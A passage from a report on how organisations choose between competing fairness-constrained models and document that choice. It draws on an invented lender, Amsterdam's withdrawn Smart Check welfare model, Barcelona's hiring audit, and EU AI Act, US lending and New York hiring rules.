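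p_s · x_t ≥ w_s

where p_s are the prices when the shopper bought x_s and w_s is what she spent. In other words, the preferred basket must have cost at least as much as the one she bought.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases could have come from someone maximising one utility function if and only if it satisfies this axiom. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent condition, that a set of inequalities has a solution, which software can check.

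Similar reasoning applies to the lender, which picks from a list instead of shopping at given prices, if it always prefers more profit and a higher ratio. Suppose that in 2027 it chooses a model with a profit of $114,000 and a ratio of 0.80 over one with $112,000 and 0.87. The rejected model is better than M3, which has the same profit but a ratio of 0.86. The lender preferred M3 to M2 in 2026, and M2, with $115,000 and 0.81, is better than the model chosen in 2027. These preferences form a cycle, so no stable way of valuing profit and equal access could have produced both choices.

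The circle doesn't show that the lender stopped caring about equal access. Its own borrowing costs may have risen so much that it needed the extra $2,000 to stay in business, or the new model may be for a different loan. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) requires consistency only within one context, such as grocery shopping or saving for retirement, and the lender can always say that 2027 was a new context. Dated accounts would show whether its borrowing costs rose. The auditor could also give the 2027 board the 2026 table and ask what it would choose if borrowing costs were the same as in 2026. If the board picks M1, its values have probably changed.

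Passing the test also proves little, because many utility functions fit the same choices. Researchers have used such tests on language models, which look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. Those researchers can give a model as many choices as they like, whereas a lender that selects one model a year may need a decade to record ten choices.

### Declaring a weight first

A weight declared beforehand is more informative because the lender's later choice can contradict it. If the board seals λ = 1 in August and then installs M2, it has broken its commitment, since M3 scores higher at that weight. If the board installs M2 first and works out its weight afterwards, it will find one between 0.43 and 0.60 that fits the choice.

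Boards may find it hard to choose a value for λ. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) describes ways of eliciting a policymaker's priorities, some of which involve changing the options and asking for a new ranking to test whether the answers are consistent. Before the search, the lender's board could answer a few hypothetical questions, such as whether it would give up $1,000 per 1,000 applicants for one more point and, if so, whether it would give up $1,500. If λ is between 0 and 2, five answers that each halve the range would fix the value of a point to within about $60. Because no money is at stake in these answers, the auditor should check them against what the board does when it is.

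### When the measure misses the value

Even an exact λ would give only the value of a point of approval ratio, and approval ratio isn't the same as equal access. *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell's (2026) audit of Barcelona's employment agency, shows how far the two can diverge. The agency's analysts search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant, so an audit of these shares alone would have found the system fair.

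When Galdón-Clavell divided the shortlists by type of job, gaps between women and men appeared. For full-time jobs, 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men made the shortlist, a ratio of 0.76, while for part-time jobs women did slightly better than men. In jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 the ratio was 0.79, and in lower-paid jobs it was about 1. These gaps show that totals can be equal even when access to the better jobs is not. They don't prove discrimination, because the data contained nothing about qualifications or experience.

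M3's overall approval ratio is 0.86, but the ratio could also be lower for some loans. Suppose half of each group asks for small loans and half for large ones, and M3 approves 60% of the more favoured group's applications for each size. If it approves 60% of the other group's applications for small loans and 43.2% for large ones, the overall ratio is still 0.86, but the ratio for large loans is 0.72.

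The approval ratio also leaves out people who never apply. In Barcelona, people aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the labour force, but the agency's data contained none of them. The agency may have failed to reach them, analysts or employers may have screened them out, or someone may have deleted their records. Galdón-Clavell found their absence by comparing the candidates with a labour survey, since comparing registered candidates only with each other would not have revealed it.

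The lender could compare its applicants with the adults in the area it serves, and report the interest rates each group pays and approval ratios by loan size. It should name these breakdowns in the contract, because if it tries 20 of them afterwards, a few may look good or bad by chance.

### Amsterdam's choice of a measure

Amsterdam considered several measures before it used a model called Smart Check, which scored welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them gender, nationality or age, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

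Lighthouse Reports obtained the model through a public records request, and the city ran tests for the reporters on data it could not legally release. The first version gave these results for people with and without Dutch citizenship.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
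| False positive share | Of all applicants, what share does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people with nothing to investigate, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The false discovery rate makes the model look harsher on Dutch applicants, while the other three measures make it look harsher on everyone else. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on efficiency. This reasoning would make a good entry under "Reasons" in a selection contract.

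But people can disagree about what an equal burden means. The table implies that about 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing worth investigating. The city measured false positives as a share of all applicants in each group. If it had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the two groups would have been equal on this measure. The model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had nothing worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

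The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the algorithm on grounds that none of the four measures covers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes a March 2022 letter in which the council called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables, including age, in response to the council's advice, but continued with the project. A model could flag every group equally and still intrude on too many people, so a contract that listed just fairness measures could have recorded this objection only under dissent.

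### What happened in the pilot

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

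The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. The gap in false positive share between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city did not know about the gap for parents because it had never checked whether applicants had children, as a spokesperson later confirmed.

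At this point the city could have written an accurate contract, with a measure, a reason for it, a comparison with the existing process and a model that passed. In 2023 it ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. According to Lighthouse Reports' analysis, the bias had reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. The model also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem.

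The training data help explain the extra investigations. More than half of the past cases in the data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Because a much larger share of the live applicants were innocent, a cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. The city could have raised it, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

The city's own account is more favourable. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile, partly because it is unclear what the city compared. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center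 article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model.

Both accounts of the model's bias may be right. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. The ratio of the two rates would be 1.22, as in the pilot, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 1.6. A pilot of that size could not establish a bias against women or rule out a serious one.

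### Stopping the model

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The formal reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. Project staff had wanted about another year to test and refine the model.

Amsterdam's decision to withdraw Smart Check applied the city's condition to the algorithm but not to its caseworkers. Applications went back to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the withdrawal "a bit like no decision". A reader who knew only that the city had withdrawn a possibly discriminatory model might conclude that discrimination had fallen, but nobody had measured whether it had.

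The city later planned to collect some of the missing evidence. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council, announces a pilot that adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion. If the city checks only suspicious files, it learns nothing about errors in the rest. Random checks would show how common errors are in each group, regardless of whom caseworkers suspect.

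A statement can also stay in a record after the evidence no longer supports it. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, lists the model as out of use. Yet the version last changed in September 2025 still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That statement describes the tests before the pilot, and the entry omits the pilot's results. Adding those results in a dated note would correct the impression without altering the original statement.

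### M3 after its first day

A similar problem could arise even if the lender leaves M3's file unchanged. Suppose money gets tight and the lender lowers the cut-off from a 16.7% risk of default to 10%. If M3 then approves 40% of the more favoured group and 30% of the other, the approval ratio is 0.75. Under the contract, a change of cut-off is grounds for reopening the choice, so in this case at least, someone should notice.

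Staff overrides are easier to miss. If employees reverse 5% of M3's approvals in the more favoured group and 15% in the other, the approval rates fall from 60% and 51.6% to 57% and 43.9%, and the ratio falls to 0.77. The contract also requires a review if the ratio is below 0.80 in any quarter, but the lender will keep reporting 0.86 if it calculates the ratio from M3's scores instead of its own final decisions. It should calculate the ratio after the model's decision, after any override and after the loan is paid out. It should also record who made each override and why.

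Analysts at Barcelona's agency did not record their search terms or why they left people off shortlists, so Galdón-Clavell could not tell how much of each gap came from the analysts, the platform or the mix of candidates. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. That decline alone would have halved the gap if the ratio of men's to women's rates had stayed the same, so something else also changed, but the data don't show what.

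Applicants change, and the lender cannot see whether the people it refuses would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse and find out how many repay in each group. Some would default, which would harm both them and the lender, so the board would have to decide how much that knowledge is worth.

### Stated and operative reasons

A recorded reason can be true without being what motivated the person who gave it. A few months after stopping Smart Check, Groot Wassink told the council that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that some parties "would have rightly criticized me". He may have been motivated by concern about discrimination and a belief that his critics would have had a point, by a wish to avoid the criticism, or by both. Either motive would lead to the same decision and the same formal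 reason.

The lender's contract records more equal access as the reason for choosing M3. But a board that cared only about avoiding a breach of the four-fifths rule might also have chosen M3, because M2's measured ratio of 0.81 is barely above the 0.80 threshold. Messages and drafts from September 2026 might show which concern people discussed. The auditor could also interview board members separately, although by 2027 they would all know the reason recorded in the contract.

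A later choice would be better evidence if the two reasons favored different models. Suppose next year's finalists include one model with a ratio of 0.88 and another with a ratio of 0.93 that earns $2,500 less. Both are safely above 0.80, so a board that worries only about regulators should take the more profitable one. A board that values a point at $600 or more should choose the other, giving up $2,500 to gain five points.

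Motives matter less when someone has fixed a condition in advance. Before the pilot, the Smart Check team knew that the city would cancel the project if the team could not correct the bias. Under such a condition, an official who cares about discrimination and one who fears headlines both have to stop when the evidence falls short. The lender's chief credit officer was similarly bound on 23 September, because the rule selected M3 regardless of what the officer hoped for. An auditor who wants to know why the lender has M3 should therefore spend most of her time examining how the board arrived at its $10,000 limit.

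## What rules require, and how record-keeping works in organisations

The auditor can examine the board's $10,000 limit only because the lender wrote it down, and few rules would have required it to. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reviews what 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings, require organisations to disclose about the models behind high-stakes decisions. The review covers ten settings, including insurance, credit scoring, hiring, bail and forensic DNA analysis. All ten require some documentation. In most, a regulator or court can also ask to test the model, and in most it can ask for the training data or source code. No setting requires pre-registration, although some researchers pre-register their studies voluntarily. Chou and colleagues conclude that disclosure short of pre-registration may not reveal why a developer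 picked a particular model.

Requirements for "some documentation" vary widely. For US and British guidance on bank models, Chou and colleagues list only the organisation's own review, while an Idaho law on bail and sentencing tools guarantees access to both the model and its training data. Their survey may have missed some rules because it relied on existing lists and a language model's search, though people read the search results.

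### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, along with hiring tools and many public-sector uses. Anyone who provides such a system must draw up technical documentation before putting it on the market or into service, and keep it up to date, under the article reproduced in Springlex's *Article 11 Technical documentation* (2024). The European Commission's *Annex IV* gives the minimum contents, and several items resemble fields of a selection contract:

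- the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions
- what the system optimises for
- any trade-offs in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to meet the Act's requirements
- the measures of accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impact, and why the performance measures suit the system
- test logs and reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible

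The lender could put its whole contract in this file, but Annex IV does not mention rejected models. A provider could give M3's AUC and approval ratio, sign the test reports, and explain why it measures approval rates, all without mentioning M4. A strict regulator might argue that explaining a design choice requires naming the alternatives. But the item on trade-offs covers only technical solutions for meeting the Act's own requirements, and the Act sets no minimum approval ratio. The board's decision to give up $10,000 of profit for more equal access may therefore fall outside that item.

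Article 9 of the Act comes closer to pre-registration, because it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. That would be hard to reconcile with the second version of the lender's rule, which cut the tolerance after the results for M1 and M4 were in the log. But the article does not require providers to deposit their thresholds with anyone else, so a regulator might see only the final version and a date the provider entered itself.

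The Act also allows providers to delete logs that a later audit may need. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but they need to keep the logs that the system generates in operation for only six months, unless other laws require longer. The lender's auditor arrived in September 2027 and rescored every application since the previous October. Under the six-month minimum, the lender could have deleted all the logs from before March 2027. The logging duty also doesn't cover the 47 runs of the search, because it applies only to the system in use.

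None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in July postponed them. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Council attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the amendment does not change the articles on prior thresholds, logging and retention.

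If a private company has a system in service before the new date, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. If the lender operated in the EU, M3 could stay outside the Act until such a change. A lender that replaced its model every year would lose this exemption sooner than one that kept an old model running. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their systems do not change.

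EU data protection law applies in the meantime. Chou and colleagues classify it as guaranteeing some documentation and giving access to the model and its training data on request or in some cases.

### The code for general-purpose models

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls more directly for the reasons behind a decision. It covers models that do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots, so it wouldn't apply to M3. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance. Before releasing one of the most capable models, they send the EU's AI Office a report. It explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable, which conditions would invalidate that justification, and how they decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

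In the lender's contract, these items correspond to the thresholds, the reasons and the conditions for reopening the choice. But the report justifies releasing one model and need not explain why the company preferred that model to a safer, less useful version.

Signing is voluntary. The Council of the European Union says such codes have limited legal effect. Following one does not create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act, but companies may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

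### US bank guidance and fair-lending rules

US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The old version, from 2011, called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. The Federal Reserve's new version devotes two sentences to documentation, which mention continuity of operations and tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions. Elsewhere, it describes documenting key modelling choices and qualitative judgements as part of validating a model.

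The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a bank that follows it closely might record in detail how M3 could cause financial losses but little about the applicants M3 refuses.

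Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination, requires lenders of all sizes to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal and generally to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months. But those reasons, such as too many missed payments, concern the applicant, so a refusal letter could be accurate without revealing that M4 would have approved her.

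The April 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B did not change the statute itself. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, point out that courts have consistently read the statute as covering disparate impact.

### Hiring tools in New York City and California

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor reports a ratio of selection rates, similar to the lender's approval ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.74, the same as M1's, and still comply.

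Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will give people a right to ask how a business used automated technology to make certain important decisions about them.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code for general-purpose models | US bank guidance | Regulation B | New York City hiring law | California hiring rules |
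|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary | Current, but not enforceable | In force, without disparate impact | In force | In force |
| Criteria | Metrics, and why they suit the system | Measures of serious risks | The bank decides | No duty | Ratio of selection rates | No duty |
| Thresholds | Ones the provider set before testing | Criteria for acceptable risk | The bank decides | No duty | No duty | No duty |
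| Rejected models | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | Comparing methods is one possible test | No duty | No duty | No explicit duty |
| Reasons | Key design choices and some trade-offs | Why the risks are acceptable | Key choices and judgements | Why the lender refused the applicant | No duty | No duty |
| Date | Documentation before market entry; dates on tests | Report by the time of release | No set date | Notice to the applicant, usually within 30 days | Audit within the past year | No set date |
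| Retention | Ten years; six months or more for logs | Ten years | No set period | 25 months for consumer applications | Summary stays public for six months after last use | Four years |
| Access | Authorities | AI Office | The bank and its examiners | Reasons for the applicant, records for regulators | Public summary | State investigators |

An organisation could comply with everything in the table without listing the models it rejected. A refused applicant would learn about M4 only if the lender volunteered the information, a regulator chose to look into it, or a lawsuit forced the lender to disclose it.

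### What lenders do in practice

Some lenders record more than the rules require. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators, about how US financial institutions test models for discrimination. They interviewed no one from a smaller institution or a state regulator, and they acknowledge that people may have made their programmes sound better than they were. The interviews took place before the April 2026 change to Regulation B.

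Everyone interviewed from an institution subject to fair-lending law described a unit responsible for complying with it. Almost all believed that they had to test their models, but practice varied beyond that. A few described thorough searches, in which the institution trained thousands of candidate models with different designs and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. One engineer's firm limited how many alternatives it would try and treated that search as evidence that it could not have done better.

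The invented lender's AUC tolerance of 0.010 is 1.3% of M1's score, and a tolerance of 0.015 would be 1.9%. The first selects M3 and the second selects M4, but both are within the range that these thorough searchers used, so common practice would not settle which tolerance the lender should have chosen.

Most interviewees mainly used a simpler method, removing one input at a time and retraining the model. With 40 inputs, this produces only 40 alternatives. Several considered the method outdated for complex models, but their firms were reluctant to change it without a regulator's approval.

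Firms nearly always set the acceptable loss of performance case by case. Staff responsible for a model's performance argued with staff responsible for fair lending over how much to accept, and some modelling teams refused to accept any. One vendor complained that firms let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet rejected much smaller losses to reduce a disparity. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model that deteriorates starts at full performance, while a weaker model costs the firm money from its first day. Still, a firm that recorded both tolerances would have to explain why they differ.

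Executives usually made the final decision. Several people described firms where the fair-lending team gave advice, and an executive could decide that a fairer model cost too much and accept the legal risk of using the original.

Many firms also keep model builders away from data on race and sex. In some, the builders could not see the results of the fairness tests and were only told to change the model. The testing team there would have to add the approval ratios to a log like the lender's. One institution let its builders use a tool that estimated bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could run it, because 150 attempts might reveal the same information indirectly. Limiting the attempts also gives a poor model fewer chances to pass by luck.

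### Defensive documentation

The record that most resembles a selection contract is a memo that firms often prepare for regulators when they want to launch a model with a disparate impact. According to one vendor, the memo covers the model, its inputs, its performance and the test results. It also records whether the firm found any viable fairer alternatives and, if it didn't use them, why not. No rule in the table expressly requires this much information about rejected models.

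But the firm has usually decided which model it wants before anyone writes the memo. Black and colleagues call this "defensive documentation", because it is meant to justify a practice to a regulator rather than find a better one. One engineer saw a large difference between firms that need to show they are trying and firms that want their search to succeed. A lawyer said their firm often skipped statistical tests of ordinary credit models, partly because it was not sure what it would change.

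A defensive memo can still be accurate and useful. If it lists M4 with its approval ratio and the reason for rejecting it, an auditor can test that reason regardless of the author's motive. A firm that wants to defend its model benefits most from a narrow search, because it can then truthfully report that it found no viable alternative. An auditor should therefore compare the memo with the search plan before reading the justification.

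Examinations did more than lawsuits to produce these records. US financial regulators can routinely examine a lender's fair-lending work, even without a complaint. One lawyer said their institution documented its searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. But even before it changed Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that it would no longer pursue bias cases based only on statistics. If examinations were the main reason for the records, lenders may now keep fewer of them. The interviews took place too early to show whether that has happened.

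### Missing audits in New York City

New York City relies on publication instead of routine inspections. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, fewer than 5% in each case.

These figures do not show that more than 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool. Others may have considered their tool exempt because a person still made the decision, and the law largely lets employers judge this for themselves. Someone who finds no report cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with lower ratios did not publish.

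A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

The city could require employers that consider themselves exempt to file a short signed statement of their reasons. An inspector could then compare the statement with the employer's software contracts. Lenders could file a similar statement when they decide that a model needs no fairness test.

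### How staff respond to record-keeping

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Respondents cited monitoring or improving the system as a purpose of record-keeping more often (74%) than legal and regulatory compliance (31%).

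Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed the organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. In their comments, seven people mentioned better compliance, five employees' wellbeing, four efficiency and only one fairness. Some said colleagues had become more careful about documenting what mattered.

However, 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One reported that colleagues had made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and reversed them after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues add that people may delay entries, describe events favourably or falsify records. The survey did not measure how often any of this happens, and it includes only one account of such reversals.

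If an analyst changed M2's approval ratio for an audit and restored it a week later, nightly deposits of hashes would show that the file had changed twice. They would not reveal that the analyst had entered a false ratio in the first place.

Some resistance may be a reaction to surveillance. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some described colleagues who had become depressed or less focused. An analyst whose manager counts failed runs against her has a reason not to log them, but an auditor needs those runs to judge whether M2 passed by luck. The lender should therefore keep its search log out of performance reviews.

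The survey measured opinions, not the accuracy of records. Most respondents had no more than five years' experience, and the questions were about algorithmic systems in general. The results are good reason to expect that some staff will resist a selection contract, but they can't be used to estimate how many contracts would be false.

### Reviewers with the power to object

The Federal Reserve's guidance describes a reviewer's role as "effective challenge". The reviewer needs enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Many of the fair-lending teams in the interviews seem to have had the expertise but not the standing, since an executive could overrule them.

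Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose stronger arrangements for companies that build the most advanced AI. A named person would own each consequential decision, which would be recorded before anyone acts on it. Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on approval would raise objections in advance. An outside supervisor, whom the company neither pays nor manages, would have the power to stop a decision. The proposal is untested, but most of it would transfer to lending.

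An outside review is most useful to a lender before the search. A reviewer who received the rule on 1 September would have had a copy with a tolerance of 0.015, so the lender could not have replaced the rule unnoticed on 21 September. She would not need to see any applicant's data or judge whether $10,000 was the right limit. Checking the final choice would take longer, because she would need the log and the model files.

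It is harder to keep a reviewer independent when the organisation chooses and pays them, since a reviewer who objects too often may lose the client. A regulator could instead assign reviewers from a list and charge lenders a fixed fee. The 2026 amendment lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors, but only for the systems that it supervises directly. These are mainly products that a company builds on its own general-purpose models, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would supervise an ordinary credit model.

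### Access without punishing honesty

A lender that documents a disparity also creates evidence against itself. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing that the law doesn't require could increase a firm's legal risk. If the lender never calculates M4's approval ratio, nobody can produce a document showing that it knew M4 was fairer.

Regulation B protects the results of some voluntary tests from use against a lender that corrects the problems it finds. But the protection covers only tests that generate new information, such as sending people to pose as applicants. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, so the lender's search log would probably not qualify.

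Extending the protection to search logs would encourage lenders to look for fairer models. It would also prevent refused applicants' lawyers, who have the strongest reason to read the logs, from seeing them. A better compromise would reduce the penalty for a disparity that the lender finds, reports and corrects, while leaving the log available to regulators and courts.

Different readers also need different versions of the record. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving the supervisor the full record, including who raised objections, and the public a summary without the objectors' names. The lender's contract identifies its objector as the head of branch lending, and anyone who works there would know who that is. Its public version could state that a senior manager preferred M4 and why. The full version should keep the job title, because the auditor may need to ask the manager when they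 first raised the point.

Under the EU's amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation through the national authority that supervises the system, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. An equality body that suspected a lender of passing over fairer models could use this power, but it would receive only the records the lender had kept.

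### Consequences for a false or missing record

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a record makes someone answerable, but that accountability also requires a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction. They want reviewers to judge a decision on what people knew at the time. If reviewers judged by outcomes, decision-makers would avoid difficult cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. By that standard, a regulator should not punish the lender just because M3's borrowers defaulted more often than expected in a recession, but it should act if the lender knowingly gave a false date for its rule.

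The expected cost of a fine matters more than its size. M3 was worth about $200,000 more than M4 over a year. If the lender thought it had a one in 20 chance of being caught with a false record, a fine would have to exceed $4 million to outweigh that gain. If it thought the chance was one in four, the fine would have to exceed only $800,000. Inspecting more often could therefore deter false records as effectively as imposing much larger fines, and would give an honest lender that made a clerical error less to fear.

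Missing records need a penalty too. If a regulator fines lenders for false logs but only reprimands them for lost ones, a lender with something to hide has a reason to lose its log. The AI Office can order companies it supervises to retain documents and can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal demands for information. A regulator of lenders could go further and treat an unexplained gap in the log as grounds for a new search at the lender's expense.

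Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest publishing how many decisions changed after someone objected. Readers could then identify a lender that had recorded 50 objections and acted on none. But a lender could inflate this number by staging objections to decisions it never meant to take, so a reviewer should also read a sample of the cases.

### Smaller firms

These duties could be expensive for a lender with two analysts. The EU's amendment lets small and medium-sized firms supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to draw up under the new rule. It also lets them scale their quality management to their size, provided the level of protection stays the same. The US guidance mostly leaves out banks with $30 billion in assets or less.

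A lender's assets are a poor guide to how much its model matters to applicants. The invented lender decides 40,000 applications a year and could do so with far less than $30 billion in assets. Regulators could scale the duties to the number of people a model affects and how much a wrong decision harms them.

Many small lenders also buy their models, so the vendor holds the search log. Black and colleagues note that US fair-lending law does not cover companies that only sell credit scores, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may not hand over their code, data or methods. A small lender can still record which products it compared, how each performed on its own applicants and why it chose the one it bought. For a record of the vendor's search, it needs a clause in the purchase contract that gives its regulator access to the vendor's log.

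A lender that trains its own models needs at least a dated selection rule deposited with someone else, a log of every run with its results, a page of reasons for its choice and a named approver. It doesn't need cryptographic proofs or an annual outside review. If a regulator instead reviewed one in ten small lenders at random each year, each would have about a 41% chance of at least one review in five years. The lenders would have to keep their records for at least five years, more than twice the 25 months that Regulation B requires for consumer applications.
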